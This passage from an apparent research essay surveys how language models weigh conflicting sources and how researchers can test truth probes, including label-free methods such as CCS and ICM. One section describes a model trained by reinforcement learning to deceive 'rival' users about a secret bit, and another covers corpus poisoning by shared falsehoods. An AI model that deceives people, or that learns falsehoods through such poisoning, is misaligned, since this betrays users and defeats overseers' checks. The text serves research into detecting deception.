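The last row should be close to 50 per cent. The excess may be due to chance, or TechNews may sound like the better authority on chatbots. TechNews was never the less reliable outlet, so that bias would have raised the other figures too. Random tags avoid this bias, and swapping the outlets' roles would have tested for it.

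The model also only had to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues tried experiments in which the model had to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, but the early results were inconclusive.

### Newspapers against novels

A pretrained model may favour some sources before an experiment begins. Li and colleagues tested for such preferences with their rival biographies. For example, they wrote five in newspaper style for one version of a person's life and five in the style of a novel for the other. The preference score is the share of test statements for which the fine-tuned model gives the first version a higher probability than the second, so 50 per cent means no preference.

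| Comparison | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspapers and novels | 63.9% |
| Scientific reports and novels | 61.8% |
| Newspapers and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspapers and scientific reports | 50.3% |
| Social media and novels | 50.2% |

The preference for newspapers over novels was strongest for birth dates, at 80.1 per cent, and averaged about 60 per cent for the other four facts. The score was 64.8 per cent when the test statements read like a novel, so a match in style between the training and test text doesn't fully explain the preference. In Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. Like pair accuracy, though, the score counts only which version ranks higher, not by how much.

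Li and colleagues explain these results with the consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns which features, such as a formal style, tend to appear in texts that agree with the rest of the data, and then learns more from texts with those features. It would therefore learn more from newspapers, which usually agree with other documents, than from novels, which often don't.

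The experiment tested the hypothesis with two groups of invented newspapers, A and B. For some people, the corpus contained one biography from each group and ten in a neutral style, each supporting either A's version or B's. For the test people, it contained only the two conflicting biographies. When the neutral biographies were evenly split, the model showed almost no preference. When they favoured A by nine to one, the model also preferred A's version for the test people, although no neutral biography mentioned them. This preference built up over about ten passes through the data.

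The same happened when the two sources differed only in the volume number of a single newspaper. The position of the source mattered, as it did for Krasheninnikov's tags. The model's activations separated the two groups when the newspaper's name came at the start of each biography but not when it came at the end, presumably because the model then read the facts before the source.

Li and colleagues could also undo a preference that the model had before fine-tuning. The model's preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when other documents supported the two equally, and reversed when they favoured novels nine to one. Agreement with other documents is therefore enough to create, erase or reverse a preference during fine-tuning. It is less certain that such agreement produced the original preference, since Li and colleagues did not manipulate pretraining. Khan and colleagues (2026),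 in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, find that language models' preferences between sources can outweigh the content and persist when the prompt asks the model to avoid them. They too call for research into where in training these preferences arise.

### When the rest of the corpus is wrong

In all three experiments, a source gains influence when it agrees with other documents. Being accurate helps a source only to the extent that those documents are accurate too.

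The effect on honest and dishonest sources can be calculated. Let p be a source's reliability and t the share of other statements that are true. Suppose that everyone who errs about a question gives the same wrong answer, and that the source errs independently of the other documents. The source agrees with another statement if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = pt + (1 − p)(1 − t)

If errors instead scatter at random over many wrong answers, two wrong statements almost never agree, and only the first term matters. For an honest source with a reliability of 0.9 and a liar with a reliability of 0.1, the formula gives:

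| Other statements that are true | Honest source, shared error | Liar, shared error | Honest source, scattered errors | Liar, scattered errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 18% | 81% | 9% |
| 60% | 58% | 42% | 54% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 40% | 42% | 58% | 36% | 4% |
| 10% | 18% | 82% | 9% | 1% |

When errors are scattered, the honest source always agrees with the rest of the corpus more than the liar does, even if nearly all of the rest is false. When the false statements share the same error, the liar agrees more once most of the other statements are false. A model that learns from agreement would then learn more from the liar's new claims than from the honest source's, even on subjects where nobody else has repeated the error. An ideal learner couldn't tell which camp is honest in this case, but the model would favour the majority.

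Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could poison a model in this way, by accident or by design. Their result at α = 0.95 also suggests that a source that has been reliable on many subjects can teach a model a falsehood even when several other documents contradict it.

### Source names in pretraining

Developers can label sources during pretraining too, for example by placing a web address before each document. Allen-Zhu and Li tried a synthetic version in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). One eighth of their training text was biographies of invented people, each of whom appeared 100 times during training. The rest was junk, meaning biographies of other people drawn from a pool so large that most never appeared and hardly any appeared twice.

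Junk data in the training corpus reduced the amount of useful knowledge stored per parameter by up to 20 times, but only by half when every useful biography began with a special token. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect on their own which web domains are rich in high-quality knowledge. However, the useful biographies were repeated more often than the junk and were no more true, so the experiment shows that a model can learn which source is worth memorising, but not that it can learn which source is right.

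In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained language models on real web pages. They put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 per cent of training, then left it out so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7 per cent on ten standard tests after 160 billion tokens. A model of the same size trained without domain names averaged 55.7 per cent after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to match 56.7. Each figure comes from a single training run.

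Gao and colleagues suggest, as a preliminary hypothesis, that the model learns to prioritise useful sources. Another possible reason is that the labels only help it organise the corpus, without any knowledge of quality. Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well, so the model did not need to know what the names meant. This result fits both hypotheses, since Krasheninnikov's tags were also random strings. Short topic labels, which contain no information about the source, did almost as well at 56.6 per cent, which favours the second hypothesis.

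Other studies have mixed results. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model given full web addresses needed only 60 billion training tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Topic labels, format labels and scores for a document's educational quality did not noticeably speed up training, although quality scores should help if the benefit comes from knowing which documents are good. *Beyond URLs* (2025) finds that the domain and the rest of the address both contribute, and notes that the domain usually indicates format and quality while the rest indicates topic. These comparisons measure general performance. To isolate trust, a researcher would have to plant conflicting claims under different domains and test which ones the model adopts.

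Labels may also make a model worse at judging unlabelled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial grammars, with and without labels that reveal hidden properties of each text. The labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not short ones, because the models became worse at inferring the hidden properties from little context. If the same holds for reliability, a model that is always given the source's name in training will have less practice at recognising an unreliable source from a few unsigned sentences.

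## Checking a learned truth direction against the generator

The activations of a model that has learned which sources to trust contain several quantities that correlate with truth, and a probe trained on truth labels can pick up any of them. A researcher who wrote the generator can find out which one the probe picked up by writing test lines in which these quantities no longer correlate. The researcher can also calculate the best score any probe could reach, or change the corpus and retrain the model.

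### What a probe may have found instead of truth

In the corpus of Anna, Ben, Carl and Dora, the two honest speakers have a reliability of 0.9 and the two liars 0.1. Suppose a probe responds only to the speaker's name and scores both honest speakers high and both liars low. Its AUROC is 0.90 on random lines from this corpus, although it carries no information about capitals. If the researcher chooses the test lines so that half of each speaker's statements are true, the probe's AUROC drops to 0.5.

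Other quantities need other test data. Each row of the table assumes a probe that responds only to the quantity in the first column:

| What the probe has found | Test data that separate it from truth | AUROC for truth |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | Statements by all four speakers, half of each speaker's being true | 0.5 |
| The answer the model is about to give | Questions put to Dora, with the true capital and her usual answer as candidates | 0 |
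| How frequent the claim is | Countries for which one false capital is more common in the corpus than the true one, with those two as candidates | 0 |
| Wording | Every country and every capital appearing equally often in true and false statements | About 0.5 |

The second row describes a real risk. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truthfulness probe to a model's first answer in a conversation, then froze the probe and tracked its output after the user replied. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output changed with the answer the model kept.

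The frequency test is fair only if the corpus gives the model some way other than frequency to tell which answer is true. If Dora writes most of the text about Avelin, for instance, the model needs enough text about other countries to learn that she is usually wrong. Otherwise even an ideal learner would fail the test.

The same capital can be right for one country and wrong for another, so a probe cannot infer the label from a single word. It could still memorise whole country-capital pairs, which is a reason to test it on facts it has not seen.

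### Two probes with different targets

The arithmetic probe of Joshi and colleagues predicts whether the model will answer truthfully. If the model always gives its most likely answer, then in the corpus with a truthful group, the labels "the answer will be truthful" and "the speaker is A or B" are the same except where the model makes mistakes. No selection of equations from this corpus can separate the two labels.

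Sampling the model's answers at random would make the labels differ about one time in ten, but the probe uses activations from before the draw, so it cannot predict the outcome. If one speaker in the corpus were truthful on half the operators, the researcher could test the probe within that speaker. The probe could then pass by detecting the operators, so the researcher would have to rule that out too.

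The four-token probe of Ravfogel and colleagues instead predicts whether the statement the model has just read is true. Its input contains no speaker names, but its predictions could still reflect frequency or the unreliability of the text. Because the two statements in an example are either both correct or both random, "this statement is false" and "this text is unreliable" are practically the same label. Separating these labels requires longer texts whose writers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

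### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

The examples used to fit a probe can make its score misleading even if every label is correct. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game about a secret bit (0 or 1). The prompt states the bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, and a code that changes on every trial sets which letter means 0 and which means 1, so a probe can't use the letter as a substitute for the bit.

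On ally trials, the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always equal. A probe fitted there to predict the true bit gets exactly the same labels as one fitted to predict the prescribed answer, so the two are a single probe under two names. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two labels are always opposite. Exchanging the labels turns the AUROC around:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

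An AUROC of 0.2 for truth is also an AUROC of 0.8 for the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B on the game. The model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for deceiving a rival, and lost points for doing the reverse. In three training runs, it ended up answering falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. These are the results at the final layer:

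| Trials used to fit the probe | AUROC for the true bit on rival trials |
|---|---|
| Ally only | 0.006 |
| Ally and rival | 1.000 |

The second figure shows that the bit is still readable, so the model has not hidden the truth or stopped representing it, although the first figure alone might suggest that. An AUROC of 0.006 also means that the first probe ranks the rival trials almost perfectly, but in reverse.

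The second probe has to rank the true bit correctly for allies as well as rivals, so reversing the first probe would not produce it. A weighted sum of "prescribed answer" and "ally or rival" cannot produce that ranking, for the same reason that no linear probe could separate the four pairs of countries and capitals before normalisation. The activations must therefore contain something besides these two features.

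The failure also depends on the layer. In all three runs, the ally-fitted probe still worked on rival trials at layer 16 of 42, so a researcher who tested only that layer would not have noticed a problem. In one run, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.354 at layer 26 to 0.008 at layer 27.

Ally-fitted probes do not fail on every model. They had AUROCs of 0.056 and 0.815 on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same game with different step and batch sizes. The version with the higher AUROC gave every rival the same value, which was false whenever the bit had the other value. The resulting deception rate of 46.5 per cent could be mistaken for half-learned deception, so Jayabahu recommends reporting deception rates separately for each value of the ground truth.

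The experiment has two major caveats. First, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial had 700 examples rather than 350, including labelled rival trials, and Jayabahu did not compare probes fitted on equal numbers. The experiment shows that the bit remains readable, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels. Second, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it.

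To examine the second caveat, Jayabahu made the bit depend on a comparison, such as whether queue P holds fewer items than queue Q. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. When the prompt stated the bit, the corresponding probe had reached 1.000 by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computes the inferred bit rather than just copying a token. But in a repeat of this experiment, the model deceived only 54.5 per cent of rivals and answered only 73.3 per cent of allies correctly. Three attempts to use reinforcement learning to train a model to deceive reliably about an inferred bit failed.

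A researcher with a synthetic corpus would make the same mistake by fitting a probe only on questions put to Anna, because the true capital is also the answer the model is about to give. Questions put to Dora separate the two, and having four capitals makes the result easier to interpret. Suppose Dora is asked about Avelin and the probe scores each capital as an answer. If the probe responds only to the answer the model is about to give, it scores Quint high and the other three equally low. The true answer, Pell, then loses to Quint and ties with Rusk and Stow, so the AUROC is one third. The ties show that the probe has no information about which capital is true. With only two possible answers, the same probe would have an AUROC of 0 and look like a perfect truth probe with the sign reversed.

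### Refitting a probe or keeping it fixed

Jayabahu found another problem when testing Llama-3.1-8B with 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference instruction and kept it fixed, then fitted a new probe on ally trials for each of the other 14 instructions. On rival trials, the new probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, while the fixed probe's AUROCs were between 0.875 and 1.000. For one instruction, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed probe had one of 0.986.

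The model's weights were the same throughout, so training cannot explain the differences. A researcher who compared only the refitted probes might have concluded that some instructions made the model hide the truth. But fixed probes are not always better. When Jayabahu fitted probes on trials that state the bit and applied them to trials where a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B had to infer it, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes fitted on the new task reached 1.000. Reporting results from both fixed and refitted probes shows whether the probe or the model's activations have changed.

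The same applies to comparisons between corpora. If a researcher trains one model on random errors and another on Dora's rule, the same fixed probe cannot be used on both because their activations differ. A fixed probe is more useful for comparing speakers, topics or prompts within a single model.

### New facts, new speakers and the possible range of scores

The arithmetic probe was tested on new operators but only on familiar speakers. A stricter test withholds both facts and speakers from the probe's training. The researcher fits the probe on half of the countries and half of the speakers, then tests it on all four combinations of old and new countries and speakers. Worse performance on new speakers suggests that the probe relied on names, and worse performance on new countries suggests that it memorised facts. The model itself must have learned the facts withheld from the probe, or it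 would have nothing to compare a statement with.

A score also needs a scale. Garg compares it with a floor, the best score possible from some simpler part of the input, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the whole input:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tried this on transformers that combine the results of simulated studies and have to infer how much the studies' true effects vary. The measure was R², the share of a quantity's variation that a prediction accounts for. On a different kind of test data, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78 per cent of the available range before the change and 82 per cent after it, so the drop in R² does not show that the model's representation deteriorated. Garg could compute both limits exactly only because the generator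 was known.

In the example with four speakers, the best possible AUROC for predicting whether a named speaker's next statement will be true is 0.90, because the errors are unpredictable. The speaker's name alone also gives 0.90, so even the best possible score wouldn't show that a probe had learned anything beyond the name. The arithmetic probe has essentially the same problem. Once the statement has been read, the best possible AUROC for judging it rises to 1, while the name alone still gives 0.90, so a probe can show that it has learned more than the name.

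### Comparing activations with the ideal posterior

A yes-or-no label makes a weak target because many quantities correlate with it. The ideal learner's posterior has a definite value after every statement, which gives a probe much more to match. For an unnamed speaker who is equally likely to be honest or a liar, it also separates two quantities that are easily confused:

| Statements so far | Is the last one true? | Probability that the speaker is reliable |
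|---|---|---|
| True, true, false | No | 0.90 |
| False, false, true | Yes | 0.10 |
| True, false | No | 0.50 |
| False, true | Yes | 0.50 |

A probe for the truth of the last statement should score the second row higher than the first, and a probe for the speaker's reliability should score the first row higher. Only the truth probe should score the last two rows differently.

Nobody appears to have run this test on a corpus about truth, but related work has developed the method. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a generator moves randomly between hidden states and emits a token at each move. Anyone who knows its rules can compute the probability of each hidden state from the tokens so far. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's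 activations to these probabilities. With three hidden states, the probabilities form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the map recovered that pattern. When they shuffled which probabilities belonged to which sequence, the fitted map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

Shai and colleagues also checked whether the model represented only its prediction of the next token. In one of their generators, different posteriors often lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between the model's representations matched those between the ideal posteriors with an R² of 0.95, against 0.31 for the next-token predictions. The model therefore kept information that was useful only for predicting later tokens. Some of this information was missing from the final layer, so they had to combine the activations of every layer to find it.

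A close match does not prove that the model learned the posterior. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) reports an R² of 0.925 for small transformers on a generator with four hidden states. The probe's error, measured as KL divergence (0 means that two distributions are identical), was 0.029, compared with 0.032 on an untrained transformer and 0.027 when the only input was the last four tokens. The hidden state was presumably easy to estimate from recent tokens, which an untrained network also passes along. In a corpus about truth, an untrained network should do much worse if the test facts are new to the probe, because it has no stored knowledge of capitals to check a statement against.

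The choice of control matters in more natural text too. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary prose while a hidden variable with eight states nudged its word choice. A smaller model trained from scratch on this prose represented the ideal posterior with an R² of 0.49. But a control model trained on text in which the eight states followed one another in a different pattern reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current state, and only about 0.08 from learning how the states follow one another. A control trained on text without the hidden variable scored much lower.

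*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to six pretrained models that read long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. The best R² for each combination was between 0.83 and 0.99. One family of generators served as a check because its posterior and next-token prediction contain the same information for a linear probe. As expected, the posterior was no easier to read than the next-token prediction for that family.

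A model can represent the posterior even if a probe at one layer matches it poorly. In the tiny transformers of Mohammadpour and Franke, the direction that encodes the evidence has only three values after attention: for, against and balanced. The final normalisation then makes the prediction stronger when two pieces of evidence agree. A probe placed before normalisation would miss the difference between one piece of evidence and two, although the model's output reflects it.

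### Changing the direction and predicting the result

A probe that matches the posterior everywhere may still read information that the model never uses. To find out, a researcher can shift the activations along the direction and see how the output changes. A known generator makes this test much more precise, because the researcher can calculate in advance what the new output should be.

Suppose a model is reading an unsigned text by either Anna or Dora and has to name the capital of Cordel. The true answer is Rusk, and Dora's is Stow. If the researcher moves the probability that the writer is Anna from 0.9 to 0.1, the model's predictions should change as follows:

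| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Rusk | 82% | 18% |
| Stow | 12% | 81% |
| Pell | 3% | 0.3% |
| Quint | 3% | 0.3% |

If the direction controlled only the model's confidence, pushing along it would move every probability towards 25 per cent, and Rusk would never fall below Stow. If only Stow's probability rose, that would show that the direction selects between two rules. With random errors, both explanations predict lower confidence in Rusk, so the intervention would distinguish between them less clearly.

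Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Beliefs in Feedback*, using sequences produced by two interacting agents, each with its own hidden state. Their transformer represented the posterior for each agent in a separate part of its activations. They replaced one agent's part with the value from a different sequence and compared the model's new prediction with the one Bayes' rule gives for that combination of posteriors. The replacement closed about 98 per cent of the gap between no effect and the ideal result, although steering was ineffective for some of the other processes they tried. In a corpus with several speakers, the same method could change the model's estimate of Dora's reliability without changing its estimate of Anna's.

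Interventions need controls as well. In the easiest setting of *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, replacing the activations with the average for a chosen hidden state reduced the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the exact predictions for that state from 0.785 to 0.323, where zero would be an exact match. Inserting the average for a wrong state raised the divergence to 0.938, so the improvement was specific to the right state.

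Predictions in experiments on truth itself have so far been less exact. Ravfogel and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements in Llama-3-8B and added three times that difference at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after several false sentences. Their theory predicts an increase but not its size.

The direction that best predicts the truth may also have little influence on the answer. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, Jayabahu measured how often the model told rivals the truth when the bit was 1. Pushing along the direction fitted on both kinds of trial varied this rate from 37 to 52 per cent, while pushing along the ally-fitted direction varied it from 16 to 93 per cent. On the reward-trained Gemma model, the direction with an AUROC of 1.000 made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful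 at the strengths tested. Each push was the same on every trial, so it could also have favoured the answer "1" regardless of the truth. A better test would push towards the true value on each trial and check the results for each value separately.

### A test protocol

A researcher can combine these checks into one procedure. Their order matters because someone who has already seen a probe's score can easily find a target that fits it.

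1. Decide what the probe should detect: the truth of the statement just read, the truthfulness of the coming answer, or the speaker's reliability. Choose the token position accordingly.
2. Test the model's behaviour before probing it. It should know the facts, and if the corpus contains Dora's rule, it should predict her answers for each country.
3. Write test sets that separate truth from the speaker, the coming answer, frequency and wording. Use the generator to calculate the floor and the ceiling for each set.
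4. Fit the probe on statements by both honest and dishonest speakers. Withhold some facts and some speakers, and use equal numbers of examples when comparing different ways of fitting it.
5. Keep the probe fixed and test it on every set, layer by layer. Report refitted probes alongside it.
6. Repeat the procedure with shuffled labels, with an untrained model, and with a model trained on a corpus where the speakers' records carry no information about their next statements.
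7. Compare the activations with the ideal posterior, especially in contexts where the speaker's reliability and the truth of the last statement point in opposite directions.
8. Calculate what the output should be after a change along the direction, then make the change. Include a wrong direction of the same length as a control.
9. Alter the generator so that the true answer becomes the rarer one for some questions, and train several new models from different starting weights. Fit the probe on the other questions and test it on these.

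Step 9 takes the most compute for a large model but little for a small one, and it addresses the weakness left by the four-token experiment. If the new probe scores the common false answer above the true one, the direction follows frequency. If the true answer scores higher, the model must be using another clue, such as the speakers' records.

Even if a direction passed every step, it would be called the "truth" direction only because of the researcher's labels. If true and false were swapped in the generator's world, the opposite direction would pass just as well. The tests would show that the model separates the two camps and uses the distinction, but not that it treats one of them as right. Nearly every step also requires the ground truth, so the tests cannot show that anyone could have found the direction without it.

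The list of rival explanations may also be incomplete. For example, a direction could track whether a claim agrees with the largest group of mutually consistent sources, which coincides with truth as long as the honest speakers form that group. A researcher who thought of this could test for it with a corpus in which the liars form the largest consistent group, but the protocol can't reveal a rival explanation that nobody has thought of.

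## Whether label-free methods find the truth

Label-free elicitation relies on structure instead of ground truth, because true statements fit together in ways that most other features of a text do not. However, a consistent liar's statements may fit together just as well.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues call their method contrast-consistent search, or CCS. The researcher adds "Yes" to a question and records the model's activations, then does the same with "No". One of the two texts is true and the other false. They also differ in their last word, so the researcher subtracts the average activations of all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No". A linear probe then turns the activations into two probabilities of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average of

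[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. But 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored the probe by whichever reading was more accurate.

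Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7 per cent of the time. Burns and colleagues then placed wrongly answered questions before the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. At least in that case, CCS did more than reproduce the answer the model was about to give.

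### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the model's predictions instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of true/false labels D with a high score

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

Here yᵢ is the label of statement xᵢ, and P is the probability the model gives that label after reading the other statements with their labels. The sum measures mutual predictability. If the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is −10.5, and if it can only guess, giving each a probability of 0.5, the sum is −69.3. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both labelled true. Without it, labelling every statement "true" would score well. The constant α sets the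 balance between mutual predictability and I(D).

Trying every set of labels is impossible, so the search starts by labeling about eight statements at random. At each step it picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

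Wen and colleagues report that models trained on these labels matched models trained on correct labels in one test on common misconceptions and another on grade-school mathematics. They also built a task that ICM should fail, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because it can only find a concept that the model already connects with the task.

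### Five ways to label the same corpus

What would these methods find in a model trained on Anna, Ben, Carl and Dora? The answer below is an analysis of the two formulas, not an experimental result. Suppose the generator also writes yes-or-no answers, such as "Asked if the capital of Avelin is Pell, Anna answers yes", and that Carl now follows Dora's rule, so both liars name Quint. The researcher asks about all four capitals for every country. At least five labelings compete:

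| Labelling | Capitals of Avelin that get a "yes" | CCS loss can approach zero | One capital per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Pell | Yes | Yes |
| Reverse of the truth | Quint, Rusk and Stow | Yes | No |
| Liars' world | Quint | Yes | Yes |
| The named speaker's usual answer | Pell for Anna and Ben, Quint for Carl and Dora | Yes | No |
| Speaker identity | All four for Anna and Ben, none for Carl and Dora | Yes | No |

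CCS's loss can't exclude any of them, because each gives opposite answers to "Yes" and "No". ICM's contradiction check is stricter. If the researcher includes the rule that a country has one capital, only the truth and the liars' world pass. When each question has only two possible answers, the liars' world is the reverse of the truth, and it also passes.

Burns and colleagues suggest that conjunctions could settle the sign of a CCS probe, meaning which of its two groups of statements is the true one. Joining a statement from each group with "and" produces a false statement, so the group in which the probe places it is the false one. This test would detect a probe that has true and false swapped. It wouldn't detect a probe that tracks what the lying sources present as true, because "and" works as usual in their claims too.

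Which rivals to the truth matter therefore depends on how the liars err. If they err at random, their claims don't form a consistent picture of the world, and they have no usual answer for a model to store. The reverse of the truth is then a rival only because the method leaves the sign open, and speaker identity is a rival only if the text names the speakers. If the liars share a systematic rule, their version of the world and the speaker's usual answer become serious rivals. A researcher may still detect the liars' version if it contradicts something else in the corpus, for instance if the liars say Quint is Avelin's capital but everyone agrees that the capital is a port and Quint lies inland. There is no such contradiction to detect if the falsehoods are globally consistent.

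Mutual predictability is hardly any better at finding the truth when liars are rare. Suppose a model has trained on passages, each by one unnamed writer who judges many claims. Honest writers, who are right 90 per cent of the time, produce 99 per cent of the passages, and liars, who are right 10 per cent of the time, produce the rest. A researcher wants labels for 100 claims, each of which names either the true capital or the false one that liars give. If 99 labels match what liars would say, the model is practically certain that a liar is writing, and it gives the matching last label a probability of 0.9. If 99 labels are true, it is practically certain that the writer is honest, and it gives the true last label the same probability. Both complete sets therefore score 100 × ln 0.9, or about −10.5.

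In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) analyse a related objective that would distinguish the true labels from the liars' labels. They calculate the probability of the whole set of labels by multiplying the probability of the first by that of the second given the first, and so on. In the example, the true labels are 99 times as probable as the liars' labels, because the rarity of liars counts once. But the objective favours whoever wrote more, so if liars wrote 99 per cent of the passages, it would favour their labels by the same factor. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee on worst-case accuracy that is best when the model's prior is close to the process that produces the right answers, and they argue that the hidden supervision comes from pretraining. A model that has learned this corpus perfectly has a prior close to the process that produced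 all the passages, including those by liars.

ICM's search also makes the prior matter again, because the model has little else to rely on early in the search. If it starts with eight random labels, there is about a one in seven chance that at least six will agree with the liars' world. A six-to-two majority is enough to outweigh odds of 99 to 1 in favour of an honest writer, so the next label would follow the liars. Later steps might or might not undo this.

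### The most prominent feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove the general version of the third column. For any yes-or-no feature h of a question, however arbitrary, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a CCS loss of exactly zero. They also prove that, for a slightly corrected loss, any probe can be turned into one that sorts the questions in any other way at the same loss. The theorems show only that such probes exist. Whether a linear probe can express them and whether training finds them depend on the model's activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments.

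Researchers asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The label-free methods' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50 per cent. Two methods simpler than CCS, one that looks for the main direction of variation and one that looks for two clusters, sorted the prompts by the random word. CCS also sorted them perfectly by that word in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's starting weights.

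A speaker's name in the four-speaker corpus could have the same effect as "Banana". The next experiment tested a feature more like the speaker's usual answer. Each prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with the opinion chosen at random, and the methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may instead have detected whether the opinion and the proposed answer were the same word. In a subtler version, Alice answered wrongly only about companies, and the prompt never gave her opinion on the text being classified. Nearly half of the CCS probes then matched Alice's wrong answers about companies, while the simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

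Burns has argued that only a few features in a model will behave like truth, so a person could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. In a synthetic corpus, the generator sets how many sets of beliefs compete with the truth. Abreu's corpus has a hundred experts who each repeat their own errors, so there are up to a hundred competing sets, although a model that only averages the experts may not store them separately.

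The results also depend on the choice of sentence pairs. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, paired true sentences with false ones that differed in one word, and took the main direction of the differences between their activations. Apart from its sign, this direction doesn't depend on which sentence in a pair is called true. On 45 pairs of common facts it had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a probe trained with labels. When some pairs contained negated sentences, the main direction was almost the same as the one that separates affirmative from negated sentences (a cosine of 0.959, where 1 means identical), and its cosine with the truth direction was 0.157. Vicidomini also notes that someone must know which sentence is true to write such pairs, so the method is "label-free" only after the pairs have been written.

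### What the "Bob" models show

Mallen and colleagues tested CCS on language models they had fine-tuned to err when the prompt names Bob but not when it names Alice. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve datasets, and each dataset has its own false rule for Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

The best-known result is that a probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. That probe used labels. It was a logistic regression fitted on Alice's questions with their correct answers, then tested on Bob's. The label-free methods did less well in the harder test, which used Bob's most difficult questions:

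| Probe | Use of labels | Gap recovered after fitting on Alice's easy questions | Gap recovered after fitting on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on "yes" and "no" versions | Throughout | 75% | Not applicable |
| CCS | Sign only | 54% | 15% |
| Main direction of the differences | Sign only | 54% | 36% |

CCS had an AUROC of about 0.71 in the first case and 0.58 in the second, on a scale where the gap runs from 0.53 to 0.87. The second case is the one that matters for elicitation, because the reason to use a label-free method is that it can use questions nobody can grade. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods gain nothing directly from being unsupervised.

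I suspect CCS does worse when Bob's questions are included because it can then pick up the speaker's usual answer or the speaker's name instead of the truth. On Alice's questions, the truth is the same as the answer the model is about to give, so CCS has fewer ways to go wrong. Difficult questions could also account for some of the drop, since the model has less information about them.

Label-free probes fitted on Alice's easy questions rarely switched to Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, whereas labelled probes sometimes did in later layers. The label-free probes' performance on Alice was also a good predictor of their performance on Bob. However, they were sensitive to wording. With about ten different phrasings, the share of the gap that CCS recovered on one model fell from 67 per cent to about zero. Adding a standard closing question to every prompt brought it back to 52 per cent.

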